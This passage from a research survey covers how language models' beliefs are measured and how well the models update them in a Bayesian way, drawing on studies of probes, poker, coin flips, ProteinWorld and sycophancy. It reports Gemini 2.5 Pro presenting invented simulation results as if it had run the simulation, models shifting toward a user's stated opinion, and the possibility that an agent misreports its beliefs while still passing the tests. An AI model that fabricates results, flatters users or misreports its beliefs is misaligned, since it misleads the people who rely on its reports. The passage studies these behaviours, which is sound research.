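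A probe's advantage over a report is also hard to interpret. Sobotka and colleagues trained their probes for the two-action game on 65% of 4,000 games, but the model received no training for its reports. Yamin, Tang and colleagues object that labelled training data brings in outside information. A probe might learn from the labels that heavy betting goes with high cards, even if the model encoded the bets without inferring anything from them. Sobotka and colleagues used only linear probes to limit this problem, and the probes did beat a rule that always guessed the most common answer in the training data. For cards and identities, the "reports" were token probabilities for the possible answers, so the comparison does not show what the models would have concluded after reasoning in writing.

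### Inferring beliefs from actions

An action can reveal a belief if the stakes are known. Suppose a college must decide whether to offer a student academic support. Write c_FP for the cost of supporting a student who would have stayed anyway, and c_FN for the cost of doing nothing before a student drops out. Support has the lower expected cost when the probability of dropping out is at least

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

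In an example from Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so p*, the probability of dropout above which offering support is the better choice, is 0.091. An agent that offers support is acting as if the probability of dropout were at least 0.091. Varying the costs narrows the range. If the agent offers support when p* is 0.167 but not when it is 0.5, it is acting as if the probability were between those values.

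This inference assumes that the agent applies the costs correctly, but when the small models answered without reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Outside such experiments, the agent's preferences are also unknown, and different beliefs can produce the same action. An airline agent that doesn't ask which day the traveller means may be sure that she means Friday, or it may be unsure but prefer not to ask. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an objective from a sequence of actions, has the same ambiguity.

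Yamin, Tang and colleagues found a way to compare a model's stated beliefs with its actions without assuming any particular preferences. If a model's stated probability that a patient is ill reflects all the information the model uses, then among patients with the same stated probability, its decision whether to diagnose the illness should not help predict who is ill. They tested this on four diagnostic tasks with DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two reasoning settings of GPT-5. In all 16 combinations of task and model configuration, the decisions did help predict who was ill, so the models were using information that their stated probabilities left out.

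The stronger models' stated probabilities usually left out only a little information that their decisions revealed. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5 to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

### One latent belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat each of a model's answers and decisions as a noisy measurement of one hidden number, the model's latent belief. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case had one yes-or-no unknown, and each model answered 16 prompts about it.

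| Type of prompt | Number | Version for kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | State the probability that the patient has the disease |
| Choice from five options | 2 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or pick a range of probabilities |
| Plain decision | 1 | Decide whether to screen the patient |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 10% |
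| Decision with costs | 4 | Assume that a missed case costs 9 times as much as a needless screening |
| Bet | 4 | Win 9 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

The last three rows are the same problem in different words. All the versions shown imply a threshold of 10%, and the versions not shown imply 5%, 20% and 33.3%.

Write z for the latent belief, a number between 0 and 1, and logit(z) for ln(z / (1 − z)). The probability that the model answers yes to decision prompt j is then

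logit P(yesⱼ | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Smolin and Wilder estimate α and β for each prompt. The decision depends more sharply on the belief when β is larger. The probability of a yes is one half when logit(z) equals −α/β. If α = 2 and β = 1, this happens at a belief of about 0.12. The stated probability varies around z, which puts the latent belief on the ordinary probability scale. β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. Without such restrictions, a single number could encode any behaviour, and a good fit would be uninformative.

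After fitting the model on some cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z in new cases from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90% of the variance in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second latent number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

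For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that came from using all the other answers. This is consistent with the findings of Yamin, Tang and colleagues, since a stated probability can contain most of a model's information and still leave some out.

Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models. When Smolin and Wilder fitted the latent-belief model on two subject areas, it also predicted the strongest models' behaviour in the third.

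High concordance shows that a model's answers agree with one another, but they could agree even if the underlying belief were wrong. The experiments also involved only a single decision about one yes-or-no fact. An agent choosing among several possible goals over dozens of steps is a harder case, and Smolin and Wilder leave settings beyond one-shot decisions to future work.

### Annotating reasoning traces

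The methods described so far need a list of candidate answers. An agent's written reasoning can reveal a goal that the researchers did not think of. The researchers or another model read the text and label the hypotheses in it, much as psychologists annotate what people say when they think aloud. But the text may name several hypotheses, and the annotator has to decide which one the agent settled on.

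*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) shows how much error can come from extracting a model's conclusion from its written reasoning. Wang had language models play Texas Hold'em poker and checked whether each action matched the conclusion of the reasoning before it. A simple program searched the text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the conclusion. By this measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its own conclusion in 26.4% of decisions and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 22.0%. Wang also had the models write their decision on a separate, labelled line. When the program used that line instead, the mismatch rate was 0.7% for Haiku and 1.8% for Gemini.

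Most of the apparent mismatch therefore came from the program. If a model writes that raising is best although it would be safer to call, a search for the last action finds "call". The program also found no conclusion in 49% of Haiku's responses and 24% of Gemini's. The comparison is cleaner for Gemini because the confidence intervals imply that both of its mismatch figures come from the same few hundred decisions, while Haiku's lower figure seems to come from a much larger set. A third model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, had a mismatch of 1.4% with the labelled line, but only 62% of its responses contained that line.

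Simple arithmetic explains the size of the effect. Let m be the true rate of mismatch and e the rate at which the program misreads the conclusion. Ignoring the few misreadings that happen to match the action, the measured rate is

m + (1 − m) × e

If the true mismatch rate m is 1.8%, a program that misreads about one conclusion in five will produce a measured rate of 22%, because when real mismatches are rare, nearly every misreading adds a false one. The same bias affects any comparison of two noisy measurements, which is why Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues calculated how large a gap to expect from sampling alone. In the puzzle game, a program that recorded the last goal mentioned at each step could show the agent repeatedly changing its mind even if the agent had preferred the pattern throughout.

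A model can label each line of its reasoning and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the chance it needed at 0.167, restated a rule under which it should raise, and then decided to call. Misapplied rules like this made up 33.4% of the errors Wang could classify for Haiku and 8.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Wang acknowledges that asking a model to set out its reasoning in this form may change how it behaves.

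### Comparing beliefs with a correct posterior

To judge whether an agent updated correctly, researchers need a task in which they know how probable each observation is under each hypothesis. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced a measure for this, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. Sobotka and colleagues apply it to both probes and reports. For two goals g and g′, with b the agent's belief before an observation o and b′ its belief afterwards, the observed update is

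ln[b′(g) / b′(g′)] − ln[b(g) / b(g′)]

and Bayes' rule says that it should equal

ln[P(o | g) / P(o | g′)]

The agent's prior does not appear in the second expression, so researchers can judge the update without agreeing with the starting assumption. In the puzzle game, the correct update for the green square against the pattern is ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.94. If the agent's probability for the green square fell from 0.6 to 0.3 and its probability for the pattern rose from 0.3 to 0.5, its update would be −1.20, which is in the right direction but only 41% of the correct size.

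The coefficient is the correlation between observed and correct updates over many observations. An agent whose updates were always 41% of the correct size would still have a perfect score of 1, so Sobotka and colleagues also report the slope. For beliefs read by probes in Llama 3.1 70B's two-action games, the slope was close to 1 in early rounds and lower in later ones, meaning that later updates were too small for the new evidence. The coefficient for beliefs read by probes fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the two-action game, and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon.

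These scores depend on the likelihoods that the researchers use. In the two-action game, the likelihoods came from the opponent's known strategies. Nobody knows the true likelihood of a bet or a clue from another language model, so for poker and The Chameleon, Sobotka and colleagues used that model's own probabilities for its possible actions. An agent may also have good reason to use other likelihoods. If it thinks there is a fair chance that it misread the grid, the level's failure to end should change its beliefs less than the calculation above assumes. For a vague request from a traveller, there is usually no agreed set of likelihoods, so no correct posterior is available.

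### Whether language models have beliefs

A measured probability might be useful without being a belief in the ordinary sense. According to interpretationism, a view associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs if treating it as a reasonably rational believer predicts its behaviour well. In a blog post on the psychology of language models, Wilder connects this view with a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage proved that an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some probability distribution, which we can then call its belief. On this view, the latent-belief results are evidence that the most capable models have beliefs, at least about the kinds of questions tested.

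One objection to interpretationism is that it makes beliefs too easy to have, since a clock is highly predictable but believes nothing. Wilder agrees that predictability is not enough, and requires the prediction to rely on what the system believes and is trying to achieve. He also concedes that strange enough beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour. Interpretationists therefore need a standard of rationality that limits which ones they may attribute. Yamin, Tang and colleagues set such a limit by letting preferences depend on the action and the patient's true state, but not directly on the evidence. If preferences could depend directly on the evidence, any choice a model made could be explained as a preference for making that choice given that evidence.

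Other critics think it is a category error to say that models have beliefs, even if doing so yields good predictions. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They also leave open whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state. Someone who thinks it does would want evidence from activations as well as behaviour. The models' sensitivity to wording is a weaker objection, because people's answers also depend on how a question is worded, and few would conclude that people have no beliefs.

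It is also unclear whether the belief would belong to the trained model, the model with a particular conversation in its context, or a character the model is playing. Smolin and Wilder found that reasoning accounts for about half of the variation in answers to the same case, which is a reason to distinguish one conversation from another. But evidence from a different passage of reasoning still helped to predict the model's answers, so the conversations had something in common.

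Researchers can avoid the dispute about machine minds by using an operational definition, as *BASIL* (2025) does when it calls a model's elicited probability estimates its "beliefs". People on either side can then check a claim that an agent's probability for the green square fell from 0.6 to 0.3. The claim is more useful if the probability also predicts the agent's next move.

A reported probability that passes such checks may still not be what the agent believes. An agent that acted at random and reported random probabilities would pass the test of whether decisions carry extra information, so Yamin, Tang and colleagues also require actions to shift with the stated probability. They describe passing both tests as closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving it, since a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

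## Prior assumptions and how well models update them

An agent with a false belief about its goal may have started from a poor prior assumption, or it may have started from a good one and then given the evidence too much or too little weight. These faults are hard to tell apart in a language model because its prior is a by-product of training, and researchers have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

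### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

According to an influential theory, models come to apply something like Bayes' rule simply by learning to predict text. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, started from the fact that the sentences of a document usually have something in common. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer what kind of document it is reading, and Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept. The same ability could explain learning from examples. When a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a model that infers the shared concept will continue with "Polish". In symbols,

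P(output | prompt) = ∫ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The left-hand side is the model's prediction. The first factor on the right is the model's prediction given a concept, and the second is the posterior probability of that concept given the prompt. The integral averages the predictions over all concepts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If the concept is a goal and the prompt is an agent's history, the second factor is the agent's belief about its goal.

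As examples accumulate, the posterior should concentrate on the right concept, θ*. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept θ relative to θ* has changed by a factor of exp(n × r(θ)), where r(θ) = (1/n) log[p(examples | θ) / p(examples | θ*)] is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r(θ) is −0.5, ten examples reduce that relative weight to less than 1% of its starting value.

Xie and colleagues proved that predictions become optimal in this way under certain conditions. Prompts don't look like real documents, because they can jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" in a way that a biography would not. The proof therefore requires each example to carry enough information about the concept to outweigh the error from these unnatural jumps. It also requires that the training data could have contained the right concept. Brown and colleagues had left open whether a model learns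 a new task from its examples or recognises one from training. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the model recognises the task, and no amount of evidence can lead it to a goal with a prior of zero.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial documents, each generated from a hidden concept. The networks learned in context, and their accuracy improved with more and longer examples. It also depended on the order of the examples, as it does in large models. Larger networks learned better in context even when they were no better at predicting the training text. The theory does not explain this because it deals only with the training data. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) later extended the Bayesian account to large models.

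### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test of the theory that works without knowing a model's prior. It applies when the order of the observations carries no information, as with repeated flips of one coin. Write Zᵢ for the i-th observation. After seeing n of them, a Bayesian learner must satisfy

P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k ≥ 1

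Its prediction for the next flip must equal its prediction for any later flip, averaged over what might happen in between. Successive predictions then form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is its current value.

Suppose a learner has seen 3 heads in 10 flips and initially thought every bias of the coin equally likely. Its probability of heads on the next flip is 1/3. Another head would raise this to 5/13, and a tail would lower it to 4/13. The average of these, weighted by the learner's current probabilities, is (1/3)(5/13) + (2/3)(4/13) = 1/3. Flips that the learner merely imagines should therefore leave its prediction unchanged on average.

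Falck and colleagues describe a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to generate the rest. If the model's predictions drift as it generates patients, it is treating its own output as evidence. They tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three kinds of artificial data. Predictions did not drift over short generated sequences, as the martingale property requires, but they did over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data the way a Bayesian learner's would. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

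Later work has softened that conclusion. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Chlon and colleagues (2026) found that models are Bayesian on average over all possible orderings of the same evidence, though not for any particular ordering. This average result is little help to an agent, which sees its evidence in one order. But an agent may not need exact Bayesian inference, and drift over long imagined sequences does not show how wrong a model is after a few real observations.

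### Why the prior matters most at the start

How far a prior can mislead an agent depends on how much evidence the agent has. Statisticians often describe beliefs about a coin's bias with a Beta(α, β) distribution, in which α and β act like counts of earlier heads and tails. The uniform prior, which treats every bias as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1). After k heads in n flips, the expected probability of heads is

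(α + k) / (α + β + n)

Compare the uniform prior with Beta(8, 2), a strong expectation of heads:

| Evidence | Prior Beta(8, 2) | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 heads in 10 flips | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 30 heads in 100 flips | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The proportion of heads is the same in the last two rows. After 10 flips, the Beta(8, 2) prior has as much weight as the evidence, and a learner that starts from it still expects heads even though most flips came up tails. After 100 flips, the prior has only one eleventh of the total weight.

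An agent inferring a goal usually has little evidence, closer to 10 coin flips than to 100. It may have only one sentence from a traveller or a few moves in a game. Two agents can both update correctly on that evidence and still favour different goals if their priors differ. An unfamiliar game that looks like a famous one could easily give an agent a misplaced prior.

In the puzzle game example, the level's failure to end was 19 times as probable under the other goals as under the green square. Suppose the true goal has a prior of 1 in 1,000, and each observation favors it over the alternatives by the same factor. The agent's probability for the true goal is then 0.27 after two observations and 0.87 after three. A small prior delays the right answer by a few observations, but the agent may have to act before it gets them.

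### Coin flips

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured both priors and updates in small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. They gave each model 50 wordings of an unfinished sentence, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and recorded the probability it assigned to "heads". Every model's prior favoured heads.

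Telling the models that a coin was biased had little effect. Models without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) generally gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%, whatever percentage the prompt stated. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. Examples worked better than descriptions. As few as three flips in the prompt brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, though even 100 flips did not make them match it.

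Gupta and colleagues then used a coin that changed. The first 50 flips came up heads with probability 0.75 and the next 50 with probability 0.25. Standard updating for a fixed coin did not match the models' predictions, but a version that gradually forgets did. Before adding each new flip to the counts, it multiplies both by a discount factor γ:

α ← γα + 1 if heads, γα if tails

β ← γβ + 1 if tails, γβ if heads

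When γ is 1, the learner forgets nothing. When γ is smaller, the total count levels off at 1/(1 − γ) as the learner sees more flips. The last column below gives that limit.

| Model | Best-fitting γ | Flips effectively remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
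| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors rather than poor updating, but the discount factors make that hard to accept in full. Some forgetting makes sense when a coin may have changed, as this one did, and the models might forget less with steadier evidence. But a game's win condition stays the same throughout a level, and an agent that effectively remembers two observations would keep forgetting what it had learned about that condition.

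### Updates in the right direction but too small

Most sentences, unlike coin flips, have no known likelihood, so *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, which introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, takes the prior, the likelihoods and the posterior from the model's own token probabilities. In one item, a model completes "My favourite author is" with William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, with and without the preceding statement "I prefer reading social observers." Separate prompts measure how probable that statement is for an admirer of each author. The study tested five model families on a dataset of 6,460 such comparisons. In each cell below, the first figure is for the smaller model and the second for the larger.

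| Family | Billions of weights | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14, 1.6 | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.35, 0.33 | 64%, 68% |
| Pythia | 0.2, 12 | 0.51, 0.68 | 0.34, 0.40 | 64%, 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7, 10 | 0.59, 0.69 | 0.30, 0.35 | 70%, 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2, 8 | 0.66, 0.74 | 0.38, 0.46 | 74%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1, 15 | 0.67, 0.74 | 0.39, 0.48 | 74%, 76% |

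The coefficient rose with model size in every family shown. But the slope stayed below 0.5, and a slope of 1 would mean that the models updated by the right amount. With a slope of 0.46, evidence that should multiply the odds of one goal over another by 19 multiplies them by about 4. According to the study, the slopes may be low because its evidence sentences were far less probable than the names. Noise in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slope. None of the models was instruction-tuned, so the figures may not carry over to the models used in agents.

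### What reasoning and tools change

All these results come from models that answered without written reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* compared newer models with and without it. Its main test, ProteinWorld, is a set of invented worlds, each with eight fictional protein classes and six experiments that give evidence about which class a sample belongs to. The prompt gives the model the prior and the exact probability distributions behind every experiment. In each of up to six rounds, the model chooses an experiment, sees the result and states a new probability for each class.

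Without reasoning, five models, including Gemma 4 31B and Phi-4, strayed far from the correct posterior after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal Bayesian agent choosing its own experiments. The stronger models often identified the likeliest class but gave it the wrong probability. In a small illustrative case, the correct probabilities after one measurement were 0.967 and 0.033 for the two classes that remained possible. Gemma gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, and exactly the correct values with it.

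That improvement was general in the easy version of ProteinWorld, where the likelihoods have a simple formula. Models that reasoned came close to the correct posterior regardless of how many experiments they had run, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. However, the models used thousands of extra tokens checking answers that were already correct.

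A harder version has no such formula, and the likelihoods have to be estimated, for example by simulating many random samples. Here is one case with four classes, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had seen two results:

| Class | Correct | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Glycorectin | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
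| Luminase | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini recognised that it needed a simulation, but it wrote as if it had run one and reported invented results. When the instructions did not allow simulation, it used rough approximations and assigned zero probability to two possibilities that had not been ruled out. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation. Gemma 4 31B, by contrast, recognised that it could not run code and did not pretend to.

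These successes required a fully specified problem. An airline agent is not given a list of everything a traveller might mean, or the probability that she would write "earlier" in each case. *From Prompts to Posteriors* comes closer to that situation with an animal-guessing game in which the model must generate the candidates and judge how well they fit. Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions, though those likelihoods could still be wrong.

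Reasoning also does not make a model's answers consistent across separate conversations. If an agent gives one goal a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.5, someone could sell it a bet on each goal for a total of 1.10, and the agent would get back only 1 whichever goal was right. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. When *From Prompts to Posteriors* asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, Dutch books were possible in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A harness that queries a model in a new conversation for each candidate goal could therefore create contradictions that a single query would avoid.

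### Why the verdicts differ

These studies reach different verdicts partly because they set different standards.

| Study | Source of the correct answer | Test | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falck and colleagues | None needed | Predictions do not drift as the model generates data | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Formula for coin flips | Predictions follow Bayesian updating, with or without forgetting | No |
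| *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* | The model's own likelihoods | Updates correlate with the correct ones | No |
| *From Prompts to Posteriors* | Known distributions in ProteinWorld | Posterior is close to the correct one | With and without |

The coherence coefficient ignores the size of the updates, so a model that updates too little can score well on it but would do badly in ProteinWorld, which compares the probabilities themselves. ProteinWorld also supplies the prior, which removes the most common fault Gupta and colleagues found, a poor prior.

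Passing the martingale test is necessary for Bayesian learning when order is irrelevant, but it is not sufficient. For example, a learner that forgets old flips at a constant rate, multiplying their weight by γ before each new flip, also passes. If its current probability of heads is p = α/(α + β), its expected probability after one more imagined flip is (γα + p) / (γ(α + β) + 1), which equals p. But it gives recent flips more weight, so it would reach different conclusions from the same flips in a different order. Because this learner passes the test, this kind of forgetting cannot explain the drift that Falck and colleagues observed.

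Written reasoning makes the largest difference to how well models update. Even the recent models in ProteinWorld did poorly when they had to produce a posterior directly from the evidence, but when they could reason in writing, they were able to write out Bayes' rule and calculate the posterior. Older negative results are therefore a better guide to agents that respond immediately than to agents that reason in writing first.

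### Updating over many turns

An agent usually receives evidence over a series of turns, with its own replies in between. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, in this format. The models estimated a coin's bias, predicted a person's film ratings from a hidden user type, and judged social conflicts or medical cases described by people with different ways of talking.

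In the coin task, the models saw 100 flips, one per turn. Their estimates usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Samanta and colleagues measured errors against a learner with a uniform prior, so a model that merely started with a preference for heads would look wrong at first. But as the Beta(8, 2) example shows, even a strong prior matters little after 100 flips, so the larger models' extreme estimates must come mainly from how they updated.

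In the film task, the prompt described four types of user, and each model received 50 ratings by a new user. It had to identify the user's type and predict her rating of another film. The figures below measure how far each model's probabilities were from the correct ones, from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

| Model | Error about the user's type | Error about the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 61 | 28 |
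| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 47 | 66 |

The larger models were better at inferring the user's type but worse at giving probabilities for what she would do. The comparison is somewhat unfair to all the models, because the prompt gave them only each type's average rating per film, while the reference calculation used the full distributions. Every model had the same handicap, so it does not by itself explain why the larger ones did worse. Stating the inferred type in the prompt improved some models' predictions, which suggests that they had not been fully using what they inferred.

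Models showed the same drift towards extremes in medical cases. They had to sort patients into four levels of urgency, and even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models classed 54 to 95% of "urgent" cases as emergencies.

Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found a more basic failure in two-player poker. They collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama 3.1 70B and compared them with two calculations, one based on the cards alone and one that also used the opponent's actions. The model gave weak ("trash") hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how common something is to begin with. An agent with the same fault might treat a far-fetched reading of a request as nearly as likely as the ordinary one.

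The poker model changed its beliefs as the opponent acted, but the changes had almost no correlation with the correct ones (about 0.06) and were three to six times too large. In the coherence study, by contrast, Llama 3 8B's updates had a correlation of 0.74 and were too small. The difference in tasks may explain much of the gap. The coherence study only tests whether a model agrees with its own judgments about which sentences go together. Poker requires a model to work out how an opponent would play each possible hand, and Sobotka and colleagues found that models' beliefs became less accurate when they had to combine several inferences.

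### When the user states an opinion

In a conversation, some of the evidence is what the user thinks. Samanta and colleagues gave models the facts of 100 disputes from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When a simulated poster told the story in conversation, the models were less inclined to blame the poster than when they only read the same facts. Larger models corrected much of this bias as more facts emerged.

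A shift towards the user's opinion can be rational, because an opinion is evidence. *BASIL* tries to isolate the part of the shift that the evidence doesn't justify. It gets a model's probability for an outcome under three versions of a prompt: one with no opinion, one in which a named third party expects the outcome, and one in which the user does. The third party is a control, so if the same opinion shifts the model's estimate further when it comes from the user, *BASIL* counts the extra shift as sycophancy. It measures each shift as a change in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

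| Model | Shift for a third party | Extra shift for the user | Extra shift applied to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

All six models moved further toward an opinion when the user held it than when someone else did, though the difference was small in the last two. GPT-4o-mini moved mostly because someone held the opinion, and only slightly further when that person was the user.

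*BASIL* also calculated the posterior implied by each model's own prior and likelihoods. When a model had already updated past that posterior, agreeing with the user increased its error. When it had updated too little, the user's opinion usually moved it closer to the right answer by accident. Averaging over all cases can therefore make sycophancy look harmless.

The control works because the user has no special authority on BASIL's questions, such as how a negotiation will end or whether an action is moral. The user is a much better source than a third party on what she wants, so an agent should revise its beliefs about her goals more in response to what she says. But her request may also include claims on which she has no special authority. If she asks an agent to fix a program and adds that the fault is in the database, the agent should take her word about what she wants fixed and treat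 her diagnosis as a guess.

### Training models to update

Developers can also train a model to update better before they deploy it. *BASIL* fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the answers that best agreed with the model's own prior and likelihoods. The extra shift when an opinion came from the user rather than a third party fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but mostly because the shift for a third party's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. The total effect of a user's opinion fell by only a third.

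Another approach is to train a model to imitate an ideal Bayesian reasoner, as Qiu and colleagues did for flight recommendations. In their task, the assistant has five rounds, each with three flights, to learn what the user prefers. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* examined what their training changes inside the model. It mainly compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B. One was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong because the assistant has still seen little evidence. The other was trained on the user's true choices, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

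The version trained on Bayesian recommendations agreed with the ideal assistant in 84% of new cases, against 69% for the version trained on true choices and about a third for the original model, which was no better than chance. The Bayesian recommendations worked better as training data even though they were sometimes wrong. This may be because true choices reflect preferences the assistant could not yet know, whereas the recommendations reflect what the evidence supports. The Bayes-trained version also made more sensible mistakes. When it chose wrongly, it gave an average probability of 52% to the ideal assistant's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other version. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version, so on this task both were insensitive to order, as Bayes' rule requires.

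A wrong recommendation can come from a wrong belief about the user or from poor use of a correct one. To separate the two, the study used probes to read each version's beliefs about the user's preferences, then calculated the best recommendation directly from those beliefs. This raised the Bayes-trained version's agreement with the ideal assistant from 84% to only 86%, so that version was already making nearly full use of the beliefs the probes could read. The other version's agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it held useful information about the user that it did not act on.

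Bayesian fine-tuning therefore improved the model's beliefs and fixed most of its failures to turn those beliefs into recommendations. Most of the remaining errors came from beliefs that were still imperfect. According to the study, its probes may have missed some information because the model's beliefs seem to be spread over many tokens and layers. The training also covered only a fixed set of possible preferences, defined by four flight features with five possible weights each, which excludes goals such as avoiding a particular airport.

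## Learning the objective from rewards and error messages

When a user picks a flight, the agent learns which option she prefers. It learns less from a score, which rates a single attempt without showing what earned the points. Usually, the harness puts earlier attempts into the context, each with its score or error message, and prompts the model to do better. Researchers call improvement under these conditions in-context reinforcement learning.

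Suppose an agent writes product descriptions for a judge whose criteria it does not know. A long, formal description gets a 3 and a short, friendly one gets a 7. The judge might reward brevity or friendliness, and the agent could find out which by writing a short, formal description. If the scores were reversed, the same two descriptions would be evidence that the judge likes length or formality. Without scores, the agent would learn nothing about the judge from the descriptions, because it wrote them itself. An agent that learns its objective from rewards should therefore behave differently if someone changes the scores, and should learn nothing about the objective if someone removes them.

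### Improvement from scored attempts

*Reward Is Enough* argues that language models can learn this way with very little help. In each round, the prompt contains the task, an instruction, and as many earlier attempts as will fit, each with its numerical score labeled "Reward". In the main version, the instruction alternates between asking for a response completely different from all earlier ones and asking for one that can earn a higher reward.

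GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 mini attempted 30 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. The table gives results for the best attempt so far. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own work, and in Reflexion it writes a reflection on each attempt for later use.

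| Method | Game of 24, problems solved | ScienceWorld, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Scored attempts in the context | 90% | 88 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Best of many independent attempts | 49% | 75 |

Performance dropped when the context kept only the last three attempts or when every score was zero. It was also much worse when the model saw no scores and was told only to try something different each time.

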